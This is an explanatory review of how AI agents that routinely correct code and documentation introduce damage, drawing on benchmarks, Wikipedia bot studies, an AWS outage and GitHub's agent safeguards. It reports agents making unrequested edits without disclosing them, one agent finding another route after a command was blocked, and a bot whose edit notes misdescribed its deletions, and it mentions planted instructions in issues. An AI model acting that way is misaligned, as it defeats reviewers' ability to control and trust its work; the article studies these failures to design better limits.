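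A sweep's false alarm resembles a mistaken complaint from a user, and agents tend to act on those too. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents made an unnecessary edit after 56 to 80% of mistaken complaints about their code, depending on the model. Its proposed remedy is to have the agent record its tests and their results before it responds to the complaint. The agent can then ask for a specific failing case instead of rewriting code that works. In the developers' own evaluation, this lowered the rate of unnecessary edits to 23 to 50%.

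Simply telling the agent to stand firm worked badly. When a complaint was justified and the code was unfinished, agents with a general rule against unnecessary changes left more than half of the real bugs unfixed. The record avoided this because it kept tested parts separate from untested ones. A sweep could similarly keep a note of which statements someone has verified, when, and against what evidence. A finding that contradicts such a note would need stronger support than one about a statement nobody has checked.

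A mistaken correction can do a lot of damage. Xu and Wu report that when Codex CLI rewrote working code to match a stale instruction file, it removed a median of 198 lines from 9 existing files. In one run, the agent replaced a named list of values with plain text constants, as the instruction file asked, and the original tests could no longer load the list. The agent had found a real contradiction between the code and the file, but it resolved it by consistently changing the code instead of the file.

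Agents also make unnecessary additions when fixing a real problem. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), about a quarter of the code that agents wrote in their first attempt at a fix was unnecessary. The steps in which the agent wrote the fix itself produced 83% of this unnecessary code, and removing it takes a reviewer who understands which parts of the fix are necessary. A program could find and delete code left over from debugging, but that made up less than 4% of the total.

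### Rewriting a file, editing a line or changing the source

The risk to unrelated content depends partly on how the agent makes the change. If it rewrites the whole file, it must reproduce every word that should stay the same. Suppose it wrongly alters one word in 10,000 and its mistakes are independent. In a 3,000-word guide, the probability of at least one unwanted change is 1 − 0.9999^3000, or about 26%.

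In a targeted edit, the agent specifies the old text and its replacement, and an ordinary program makes the substitution, leaving the rest of the file unchanged. With a replacement of 20 words, the same error rate gives about a 0.2% probability of an error. But a targeted edit can miss a second place where the number appears. It can also change text it shouldn't, if the agent replaces every "60 seconds" in the guide and one of them describes a different timeout.

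If a program generates the file, the agent should correct the source rather than the file, as Rana and Ivanov do with their tasks. But a mistake in the source reaches every copy. If the generator is a language model, running it again carries the same risks as rewriting the file.

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes a task that required updating values in a workbook. The agent got the current values right but reportedly replaced a formula that calculated an average with a fixed number. That number won't update when the data change, and a reader who sees only the displayed value today can't tell that the formula is gone.

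Wu and Wu tested three agents, Codex, WorkBuddy and Doubao, on 170 edits to spreadsheets, presentations and documents. They checked first whether the agents made the requested changes, and then whether everything else stayed the same. For two of the agents, the two results can be compared on the easier tasks.

| Tasks | Agent | All requested changes right | Rest of the file intact as well |
|---|---|---|---|
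| 50 easy | Codex | 50 | 42 |
| 70 medium | Codex | 49 | 44 |
| 70 medium | WorkBuddy | 45 | 37 |

In all eight of Codex's failures on the easy tasks, a hidden worksheet had become visible. This is a minor fault, and since it happened the same way each time, the software that saved the file may well have caused it. Still, a person who checks only the corrected cell can miss a change like this elsewhere in the file.

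The medium tasks produced more serious failures. In one, the agent changed a rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counts as late, but left a flight delayed exactly 15 minutes listed as "on time" in the summary. In another, it changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance and dropped the condition that the invoice must comply with the contract's requirements. A sweep would find the flight contradiction if it compared the rule with the summary. It would probably not find the missing condition, because nothing in the new text contradicts anything else.

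No agent passed any of the 50 hard tasks, each of which involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. Every agent missed at least one requested change in every task, so damage to other content was not the only reason they failed. The grading may have been too harsh, because a single failed check failed the whole task, some checks required exact wording, and no person judged whether the files would have been acceptable.

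Some developers restrict what the agent can do. *RLDE* (2026) describes a system that corrects learners' English using a fixed set of edit operations and a penalty for changing the meaning. In the developers' own evaluation, 12.4% of the system's edits were unnecessary, compared with 22.1% for GPT-4, now an old model. The restriction also had a drawback, since GPT-4's texts received a slightly higher overall score, 4.6 out of 5 against 4.4.

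*EditPPT* (2026) applies a similar idea to slides. One component identifies the objects to change, specialised components edit them with predefined tools, and a final check looks for damage. The developers found that dividing the work this way kept edits closer to their intended scope, and that the final check helped the system recover from damaging edits. They didn't test the predefined tools against an agent that writes its own editing code, so they haven't measured the benefit of restricting the tools.

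### DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured damage to documents on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents, mostly of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that language models process). They cover 52 professional domains, including accounting, music notation, crystallography and Python programming.

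Unwanted changes are hard to measure because someone has to know what the edited document should look like. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by using only reversible edits. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage.

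A program for each domain compares the result with the original and gives a score from 0 to 100%. It ignores differences that don't matter, such as a new order of ingredients in a recipe or 200 g of butter written as 0.2 kg, but changing the amount to 800 g lowers the score. Laban and colleagues ran ten such round trips in a row, or 20 edits, each starting from the previous result. The model also received related documents that it didn't need for the task.

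In a test of 19 models, every model damaged the documents it edited. After 20 edits, an average of half the content was lost or wrong, though the best three models did less damage.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
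| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

These three lost about 25% on average. The last column gives the share of runs with at least one round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more. These drops account for about 80% of the total loss. Most round trips were nearly perfect, and then one lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more. Independent single-word mistakes would not produce this pattern.

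The best models mostly kept the number of items the same but got their content wrong, while weaker models mostly deleted content. Checking a file's length would therefore miss much of the damage the best models do.

Results varied widely between domains. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for work in a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. In Python, 17 of the 19 models reached that level, and it was the only domain where most did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached it in 11 of the 52 domains. A sweep agent that handles a team's code safely may still damage the team's price lists or meeting notes.

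After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% on documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing unneeded documents raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%. This improvement supports giving a sweep agent only the files a correction requires, once it has finished searching.

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out each changed document in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse with them, by about 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 still scored highest, but its score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

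### Does DELEGATE-52 apply to small corrections?

The result with tools attracted the most criticism. In the discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the user simonw objected that a tool for writing whole files only adds a step to the same risky process. Coding agents normally have a command that replaces a specific piece of text. The experiment didn't test such a command, although the models could have written code to do the same thing, and the better ones did run code more often.

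Other users disagreed about how much such a command would help. On Hacker News, one developer of coding agents doubted that replacing text is more accurate than rewriting a file, and another reported that current models do both well with code. A third user described an agent that kept removing a crude phrase from a project's introduction while editing other parts of the file, sometimes without reporting the change. These are personal impressions and don't settle the question.

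Microsoft, which employs the researchers, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It reports a loss of roughly 19 to 34% for strong models and less than 1% for Python. It cautions that the basic tools don't represent production systems, which it argues can reduce the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and provides no measurements of how much damage these methods prevent.

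In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, Danjou recommends the automatic checks that programmers already use on human work. Those checks would catch a file that no longer has a valid format, but not a wrong quantity, such as 800 g of butter in a recipe that is otherwise in order.

No one appears to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 on newer models. Those models would probably score higher, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4 in 16 months, but how much higher is unknown.

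Even for the models tested, the 25% loss is not an estimate of how much damage a sweep agent would do to a document in 20 corrections. Most of the edits reorganised a whole document, and Laban and colleagues found that splitting, merging and classifying were much harder for GPT-5.2 than local changes to text. Changing 60 to 30 is a local change. Nobody checked the work or undid bad edits between steps, whereas a team can review each of a sweep agent's corrections and undo the bad ones. The scores also combine the damage done by an edit with the damage done by its reversal, and a sweep agent doesn't normally reverse its own work.

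Other features of the experiment do resemble a sweep. Each edit took place in a new session, which had no memory of earlier ones and started from the document the previous session had left. When an edit damaged the document, the next session got no warning.

The rare large failures probably matter most for a team that wants to check its sweep agent. After two edits, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had one, or roughly 3.3% per edit. If small corrections were ten times safer, about one in every 300 would still cause a large failure. A person who checked 20 of those 300 corrections at random would have about a 7% chance of finding it. An ordinary program that compares each file before and after the correction could check all 300 and hold back any correction that changed more than the lines named in the finding.

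## How can repeated correction make things worse?

A sweep agent repeatedly returns to the same files, so small faults in its corrections can accumulate. The number of errors rises or falls depending on how many each correction adds and how many come from other work. A simple model illustrates this relationship, but neither the model nor its numbers come from a published study.

### A balance of defects

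Suppose a team's artifacts contain D defects when a sweep begins. The agent acts on a share d of them and fixes a share q of those. Each attempt also creates k new defects on average, for instance when the agent drops a warning from a neighbouring sentence. False alarms lead the agent to spoil f statements that were right, and other work adds g new defects before the next sweep. The next sweep then starts with

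next D = D − d × (q − k) × D + f + g

If q is larger than k, the number of defects moves towards the level at which each sweep removes as many as arrive:

settled level = (g + f) / (d × (q − k))

If k is at least q, there is no such level and the number keeps growing. The table starts from 100 defects and uses g = 10, f = 2, d = 0.6 and q = 0.9.

| New defects per attempt (k) | After 1 sweep | After 5 sweeps | After 20 sweeps | Settled level |
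|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64 | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 63 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 112 | 160 | 340 | none |
| 1.0 | 118 | 201 | 762 | none |
| No sweeps | 110 | 150 | 300 | none |

With k = 0.5, the agent adds more than half as many defects as it fixes, but the team is still much better off than without sweeps. With k = 0.9, the team would be better off turning the agent off. k could reach 0.9 or more because one misunderstood correction can put a wrong value into several files at once.

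Running the agent twice as often cuts the settled level of defects by less than half. Only 5 new defects arrive between sweeps, but the agent still spoils 2 correct statements in each sweep. With k = 0.1, the settled level falls from 25 to about 15. No matter how often the agent runs, the level can't fall below f / (d × (q − k)), or about 4. When a set of documents has fewer defects than that, a sweep adds more than it removes.

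The model optimistically assumes that a defect the agent misses tonight has the same chance of discovery tomorrow. If the agent can instead recognise only 60% of new defects, however many times it checks, the other 40% stay for good, and the total rises without limit even if every correction is perfect. Real agents probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since they do miss some kinds of defect persistently.

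A team can't infer k from the number of findings per sweep. The uneven counts in Calboreanu's nine rounds, for example, could reflect new defects from his fixes or a better search for old ones. To estimate k, the team has to check whether a sample of corrections introduced errors.

### Experiments on repeated revision

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) measured what happens when a model repeatedly revises its own output without human intervention between rounds. The researchers started with ten pieces of security-critical code in C and Java, in which analysis tools and experts had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 versions. The researchers checked every version with analysis tools and by hand.

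Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. The instruction made a large difference.

| Instruction | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code faster | 124 | 37 |
| Improve the code, with no details | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

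The instruction in the last row is the most like a sweep for errors. Even with that instruction, GPT-4o introduced about four vulnerabilities per piece of code over ten rounds. About 27% of the rounds made the code more secure on balance, and most of those were among the first three. Later rounds cancelled those gains. The model often replaced standard security functions with its own versions, or added layers of encryption and validation that didn't work properly together.

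One of the clearest examples came from the vaguest instruction. A database function initially kept user input separate from commands. GPT-4o removed this safeguard in round 2 while simplifying the code, and in round 4 it began to build commands by joining pieces of text. By round 10, an attacker could have inserted commands in several places.

The starting code in this experiment had no known vulnerabilities, so GPT-4o had nothing to fix at first and could only add problems. The results therefore don't show that revision does more harm than good on faulty code. In terms of the model, the experiment provides evidence about f and k but very little about q. GPT-4o also had to revise the code every time, whereas a sweep agent can leave a file alone. The study is therefore a good argument against asking an agent to "improve" files for which it has no specific finding.

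Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three consecutive rounds without human review. That seems sensible, but they didn't test whether a review after the third round would prevent the later damage. They also found no significant difference between adjacent rounds, so their results give no particular reason to choose three rounds over two or four.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o. It found a degradation rate of 28.6% even when the prompts explicitly asked for stronger security. It attributes this to the model balancing security against speed, new functions and ease of maintenance in every round, and sometimes dropping a security check in favor of one of the others. If that is right, a team should protect such checks with tests instead of relying on a reminder in the prompt. Both experiments used a model from 2024, and newer models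 may add fewer vulnerabilities.

Newer models still have trouble keeping code well organised. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. At every stage the agent received a new requirement and had to extend its earlier code, without remembering the earlier conversation or ever seeing the tests.

The researchers tracked two measures of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Each function's complexity is its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length.

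Erosion increased during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to support seven command-line options. It wrote nearly identical code for each one instead of a shared helper, and over eight stages the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. GPT-5.5 did best on correctness but passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the stages.

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and it increased over time in 53% of the open-source projects. The comparison of growth is rough because each stage of the benchmark adds a substantial feature to a small new program, while a typical change to an established project may be minor.

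Better instructions improved the code but mostly didn't stop the decay. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish, so decay isn't inevitable.

The agents in *SlopCodeBench* were adding features, so the defects they introduced count toward g, the defects in the model that arrive from other work. The result is therefore more of an argument for cleaning up than evidence that it does harm. None of the runs included a cleanup between stages, so it is unknown whether a sweep would slow the decay or add to it.

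### Losing the evidence of an error

The model also assumes that a bad correction leaves something for the next sweep to find, and that one correction doesn't affect another. Neither is always true. The problems in the rest of this section are well documented elsewhere, but nobody appears to have measured how often they occur in working sweep agents. The evidence for them comes from coding agents, a mathematical argument, simple Wikipedia bots and an outage at Amazon.

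In the timeout example, suppose the team lowered the limit to 30 seconds on purpose, because longer requests were blocking the servers. An agent finds 30 in the code and 60 in two other files, so it changes the code to 60. Before this change, anyone comparing the files could have noticed the conflict. Now the files agree, so every later comparison will pass. An agent that writes a tutorial next month will copy the 60, and four files will then contain the wrong limit.

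The value 30 is still in the version history, but a later agent that looks there may find a change titled "Correct timeout to match documentation". It could easily mistake this for a considered decision by someone who knew the service.

Suppose a sweep finds 100 contradictions, each between one right statement and one wrong one, and the agent chooses the right side 90 times. In the other ten cases it overwrites the right statement, so the wrong value now appears twice. The number of wrong statements falls from 100 to 20, but a search for contradictions can no longer find any of them. The next sweep will find no contradictions, just as if the agent had chosen correctly every time, so a team that measures success by the number of contradictions won't notice these errors accumulating with every batch.

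Part of this process occurred in Xu and Wu's experiment, when Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file, which removed the contradiction between them. The original tests usually failed afterwards, leaving some evidence of the mistake, but in three runs they didn't reveal it. A later sweep would presumably have missed these errors, but Xu and Wu didn't audit the projects again to test this.

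Tests can preserve evidence only if the agent doesn't rewrite them to fit its correction. The agent should also record the value it rejected and why, so that a later sweep can reopen the question if new evidence appears.

### Reacting to random variation

A sweep agent can also do harm by correcting chance variation as if it were an error. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated the problem with a funnel and a marble, in an experiment he credited to Lloyd Nelson. Someone aims the funnel at a target on the floor, drops a marble through it and marks where the marble stops. The marble rolls a little differently each time, so the marks scatter around the target even if the aim is perfect.

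*Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) gives the rules for moving the funnel between drops. The best rule is to leave the funnel alone, though compensating for each error seems reasonable. If the marble stops 3 cm to the right of the target, for example, the experimenter moves the funnel 3 cm to the left of its current position.

We can see why this fails by measuring positions along a line with the target at 0. The funnel starts at 0, and the drops have independent random errors e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, each with variance σ².

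- The first marble stops at e₁, so the funnel moves to −e₁.
- The second marble stops at e₂ − e₁. The funnel moves by the opposite amount, from −e₁ to −e₂.
- The third marble stops at e₃ − e₂, and the pattern continues.

From the second drop on, each result's distance from the target is its own random error minus the random error of the previous drop. The errors are independent, so their variances add to σ² + σ² = 2σ², twice what the variance would be if nobody touched the funnel. The typical distance from the target is larger by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

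Another rule is to place the funnel directly over the last mark, to try to make each result match the one before. The second marble then stops at e₁ + e₂, and the nth at the sum of all n errors, which has variance n × σ². This is a random walk, in which nothing pulls the marbles back toward the target. After 100 drops, the typical distance from the target is ten times as large as after one.

*Tampering Dynamics*, by Georgantzas and Orsini, gives an example of the random walk that applies almost directly to documentation. A firm draws up blueprints for a building, then redraws them for each renovation from the most recent set. Small mistakes accumulate until the blueprints differ substantially from the building. An agent that updates a summary every week from last week's summary, rather than from the original documents, has the same problem. The models in DELEGATE-52 had it too, since they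 started each edit from the previous result.

A team could make its agent's results more variable by adjusting the agent after every deviation from a target. Suppose a sweep should produce about 20 findings a night, and the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4. After a night with 26 findings, an automatic adjustment makes the agent stricter, enough to remove 6. After a night with 17, it makes the agent more lenient, enough to add 3. If this happens every night, the standard deviation rises from 4 to about 5.7, although the documents haven't changed.

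The funnel experiment's lesson doesn't apply to every process. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, points out that industries with continuous processes have used active adjustment with excellent results for decades. The funnel stays where someone put it, so its aim never needs correcting. Many industrial processes drift, and leaving those alone is a mistake. Documentation drifts too. A documented timeout that is wrong tonight will still be wrong tomorrow, so correcting it isn't a reaction to chance.

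Deming's result matters most for judgments that vary between runs, such as whether a paragraph is unclear or a function is too long. A team can check for this variation by running the same sweep twice on unchanged files. If a finding appears in only one run, the agent should have stronger evidence before it makes an edit.

When a setting may drift, a small adjustment is a reasonable compromise. If the funnel is moved by only a fraction a of the last error, the same algebra gives a variance of 2σ² / (2 − a). With a = 0.2, the variance is only 11% higher than without adjustment. If someone knocks the funnel out of position, ten of these adjustments still remove about 89% of the shift on average.

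### Agents that undo each other's work

Two agents with different rules can each correct what the other did. Suppose one agent updates documents to match the code, and another updates the code to match its documented behaviour. Both read the files at midnight and find that a value is 30 in the code and 60 in the documents. One changes the documents to 30 while the other changes the code to 60. The changes are in different files, so both merge without a conflict. The next night, the agents find the numbers reversed and switch them back.

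The best evidence on conflicts between automated editors comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots that make routine edits. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) covers reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. A revert undoes another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the article. On the English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each person reverted other people 3 times. Bots typically took about a month to respond, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots built to help could end up in continuous disagreement, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

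They noted that bots make far more edits than people and that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. The press coverage still gave many readers the impression that Wikipedia's bots were out of control.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disputed that bots are usually in conflict when one reverts another. They collected 561,936 of these reverts to articles in seven languages up to 2016, read individual cases, and then classified the rest using the notes that bots leave with their edits.

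Two housekeeping tasks accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. Bots were updating links between language editions or repairing redirects, which send readers from an alternative title to the article. If a person renames an article, a bot updates the redirect. If someone later restores the old name, another bot changes the redirect back. The database records this as a revert, even though both bots worked correctly and the disagreement was between the people who renamed the article.

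In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that page. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5%, and at most 4%, of the reverts were real conflicts between bots.

The two studies are not directly comparable. The later one, by Geiger and Halfaker, includes 2013, when bots removed many links that a new central database had made unnecessary. Those one-off removals lower the share of reverts that drew a response. Tsvetkova and colleagues also measured back-and-forth by following pairs of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker counted exchanges on each page. But Geiger and Halfaker examined what the bots were doing, which makes their account of the causes more convincing.

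Some of the real conflicts could easily happen between sweep agents:

- Mathbot wrote links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, until someone pointed it out.
- CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference. AnomieBOT repaired the damage and CyberBot II deleted it again, for a total of 396 reverts on 15 pages. CyberBot II's notes continued to describe its edits as rescuing sources.
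- After a decision to rename a category, an administrator gave Cydebot the new name but forgot to update a page that RussBot relied on. The bots moved the same articles back and forth because each had a different source of truth.

In the first two cases, the bots' owners didn't disagree about anything. Conflicts were rare, but they can continue for years because programs don't get tired.

An ordinary program can check for this by looking for corrections that restore a value another agent recently replaced. The redirects show that a match doesn't prove a conflict, so the program should pause the correction and refer it to a person. How often language-model agents would get into these loops is unknown. Wikipedia's bots followed fixed rules, whereas a language model could read the edit history and detect the pattern, or vary its edits enough that a simple check would miss them.

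### Correcting from outdated information

What an agent reads in a file can be out of date by the time it makes a change. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an October 2025 outage that shows how much damage this can do, although it involved ordinary automation and no AI agent.

DynamoDB is a database service on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates a name into the addresses of servers. A component called the Planner regularly produced a new plan listing the servers to use. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, worked independently to put the plans into effect. Shortly before midnight on 19 October, the following happened in Amazon's Northern Virginia region:

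1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began to apply it. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It didn't repeat its check, which was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor ran a cleanup that deleted plans much older than its own. One of these was the plan that had just come back into use.

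All the addresses for DynamoDB's main entry disappeared. The deletion also meant no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the damage by hand. They restored the directory after a little more than two and a half hours, but problems in other services continued into the next afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

The cleanup treated anything old as unused, which was normally correct. A sweep agent that deletes outdated documents could make the same mistake if someone has just started using one of them again. It should check whether a document is in use immediately before deleting it, and ideally check and delete in a single step, so that nothing can change in between.

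Corrections to text carry a similar risk. Suppose an agent reads 30 in the code at one o'clock and prepares to change both documents. At half past one, an engineer decides that the cut was a mistake and restores 60. At two, the agent's correction merges and makes two correct documents wrong. Version control doesn't warn anyone, because it looks for competing changes to the same lines, and here the engineer changed the code while the agent changed the documents.

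The longer a correction waits for approval, the more likely it is that the files it relies on have changed. If each file has a 1% chance of changing on any day, and a correction relies on three files, the chance that at least one has changed after ten days is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. The agent should therefore record which version of each file it used as evidence, and a program should compare those versions with the current ones just before the merge. If any differ, the agent needs to recheck the finding, because most changes won't affect it but some will.

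Later in the same outage, another automatic system acted on incomplete information. Amazon's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, regularly test their own components and the servers behind them, and remove any that fail. New servers were entering service before their network settings had reached them, so some tests failed even though the equipment was healthy. The system removed equipment from the directory, then restored it when the next test succeeded. This switching overloaded the testing system, and the resulting delays caused it to take more capacity out of service.

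A sweep could react in the same way if it runs halfway through a release, when the new code has merged but its documentation isn't due for another hour. The agent would find many contradictions between the new code and the old documentation, and might start correcting them. At Amazon, the connection errors stopped after engineers turned off the automatic removal. AWS then announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when tests fail.

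## What limits do working systems place on sweep agents, and what do they report?

GitHub has published more than most companies about how it restricts sweep agents and what they achieve. Its tool GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe a recurring job in a text file, with settings at the top and plain English instructions below. The tool turns the file into an automated job that starts an AI agent. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 25,014 of these jobs in 5,051 repositories. Of the 6,040 jobs with available execution logs, 79% had run on a schedule. Many jobs sort incoming issues or review new code, but GitHub's own repository also runs agents that clean up code and check documentation.

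### Reading without writing

By default, the agent can read the repository but can't change it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that an agent reads text from strangers, such as web pages and issues (reports and requests posted on a project), where an attacker can hide instructions. An agent with passwords and write access might then publish the passwords or flood the project with pointless requests. GitHub therefore keeps passwords out of the agent's reach and restricts its internet access. Read-only access also limits the damage from the agent's own mistakes. In the timeout example, an agent that mistakenly concludes the value in the code should be 60 can't change it.

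To change anything, the agent has to go through a system called Safe Outputs:

1. The team lists what the agent may produce, such as one pull request or one comment.
2. While the agent works, it can only record requests, and nothing in the repository changes.
3. After the agent has finished, ordinary programs drop any request that isn't on the list or exceeds the permitted number. They also remove secrets and unwanted links from the text.
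4. A separate job with permission to write carries out the remaining requests.

Because these checks run after the agent has finished, it can't respond to a refusal by looking for another route. Khelifi and colleagues describe an issue-sorting agent that found another route when its settings blocked the command it tried to use to publish a summary. After receiving an error, it announced a different approach and published the summary anyway. This did no harm, since publishing the summary was its job, but it shows that blocking one command may not prevent the action.

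People who write these jobs rarely add such protections themselves. In a sample of almost 300 files, *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* found constraints in more than 93%, but safety instructions in only 25% and a defence against planted instructions in 9.4%.

Safe Outputs restricts the kinds of action an agent can take but does little to check whether an action is correct. A pull request that wrongly raises the limit in the code to 60 could pass all four steps.

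### Proposals and protected files

A person therefore has to judge the content. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the tool opens an agent's pull requests as drafts by default, and the agent can't override this. In GitHub's design, agents don't merge code, so a wrong correction can't take effect before someone has seen it.

However, pull requests from these agents don't start the repository's automated tests unless the team changes the default settings. A reviewer who sees no failed tests might assume the tests passed when they never ran.

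Files can also change while the agent is working. The tool tries to merge the agent's edit with the latest version and leaves any conflict for a person to resolve. This catches competing edits to the same lines but not a change to another file that the agent used as evidence.

Because some files are too influential for routine edits, the tool by default refuses to change dependency lists, security settings, the project's README and instruction files such as AGENTS.md. A bad edit to an instruction file could mislead every later session, but a complete ban would leave stale files uncorrected. The tool therefore has a setting that saves the proposed change and opens an issue so a person can decide whether to apply it.

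Khelifi and colleagues describe a similar case in a Microsoft repository. A weekly agent read the feedback on 49 pull requests and proposed new rules for the repository's coding agents. The repository's settings prevented it from opening a pull request, so it saved the changes and opened an issue. A maintainer then refined the rules and merged them.

A team can also limit an agent to changing only the files on a list. If the agent in the timeout example could edit only the documentation folder, it could still choose the wrong side, but it couldn't change the service.

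### Small changes that expire

Caps limit how often an agent can repeat a misunderstanding before someone notices. The tool's defaults are one pull request per run, with at most 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes of changes. The pull request limit is strict, but 1,024 kilobytes is roughly 170,000 words of English. A team whose agent corrects single sentences should set a much lower size limit.

GitHub's own agents have tighter caps. One removes at most five unused functions per run. Another, PureLock, writes tests for up to three functions a day and then doesn't revisit those functions for 60 days. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that among 33,596 pull requests from coding agents, the unmerged ones tended to be larger. This is modest support for small changes, but it doesn't prove that splitting a change would help, since the pattern may be partly due to harder tasks needing larger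 changes.

The agent jsweep is a clear example of a small, limited sweep. According to GitHub, it cleans up one JavaScript file a day in a single folder, starting with files where programmers had switched off type checking. A helper agent reads only the first 80 lines and decides whether the file is worth cleaning. If it isn't, jsweep stops. Otherwise, jsweep simplifies the file and opens a draft pull request, which closes automatically after two days if nobody has merged it. jsweep keeps a list of the files it has handled so it can work through the whole folder.

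The expiry date stops unread proposals from piling up and limits how outdated they can get. In the earlier example of a correction that relies on three files, the chance that at least one has changed is 6% after two days and 26% after ten. But a good correction disappears if the reviewer is away for a long weekend, and jsweep may not return to that file for months if it has already marked it as handled.

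A cap on each agent's pull requests doesn't limit the total, because twenty agents with one each still produce twenty. GitHub's "Issue Monster", which assigns open issues to the coding agent Copilot, limits the total by doing nothing if Copilot already has five or more draft pull requests open. It also waits if important tests are failing, which should stop it from adding work while the code is broken.

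### Separate agents for finding and fixing

When an agent finds and fixes a problem in the same run, nobody can discard a false finding before the agent acts on it. Several of GitHub's agents only write reports. GitHub's example is Typist, which looks for places where code should be more specific about the type of data it handles. In one report, Typist counted 477 uses of a very loose data type. A person then asked a planning agent to turn the report into tasks. It created five, and Copilot completed four.

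*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* describes a longer chain in the repository for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates test failures and files issues. A second reads the issues and either opens a draft pull request or asks the code's owners for help. A third reviews the work of both every day, along with comments from maintainers, and proposes changes to the first two agents' instructions. After a rejected attempt to change a cryptography test, the third agent proposed a rule to send such cases to specialists. The rule took effect after a review.

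Separating finding from fixing helps only if someone or something checks each finding before the fix. A fixing agent that acts on every issue without checking it may edit correct code, as Mehta's agents did. The fixing agent should therefore confirm the problem itself and be able to close the issue without making a change.

### Checks, records and rollback

Checking again after a fix can catch damage the fixing agent missed. PureLock reruns the formatting checks and tests before it opens a pull request. The agent that removes unused functions rebuilds the program, since the build would fail if something still needed a removed function. In one pull request, that agent listed every function and test it had removed and noted that one check had failed for an unrelated reason.

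Recording the reason for each change keeps later agents from treating a guess as a considered decision. *Under the hood* describes detailed logs of the agent's network traffic, tool use and exchanges with the model. These logs are useful soon after an incident, but Khelifi and colleagues note that GitHub deletes the logs of public repositories after at most 90 days. The reason for a correction should therefore be in the pull request or the version history, where it will last as long as the change does.

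Agents' own records can also become outdated. In August 2026, GitHub's "ESLint Refiner", which audits the project's code-checking rules, found that its memory file had been out of date for weeks while it kept filing issues. It rebuilt the file by searching the issues.

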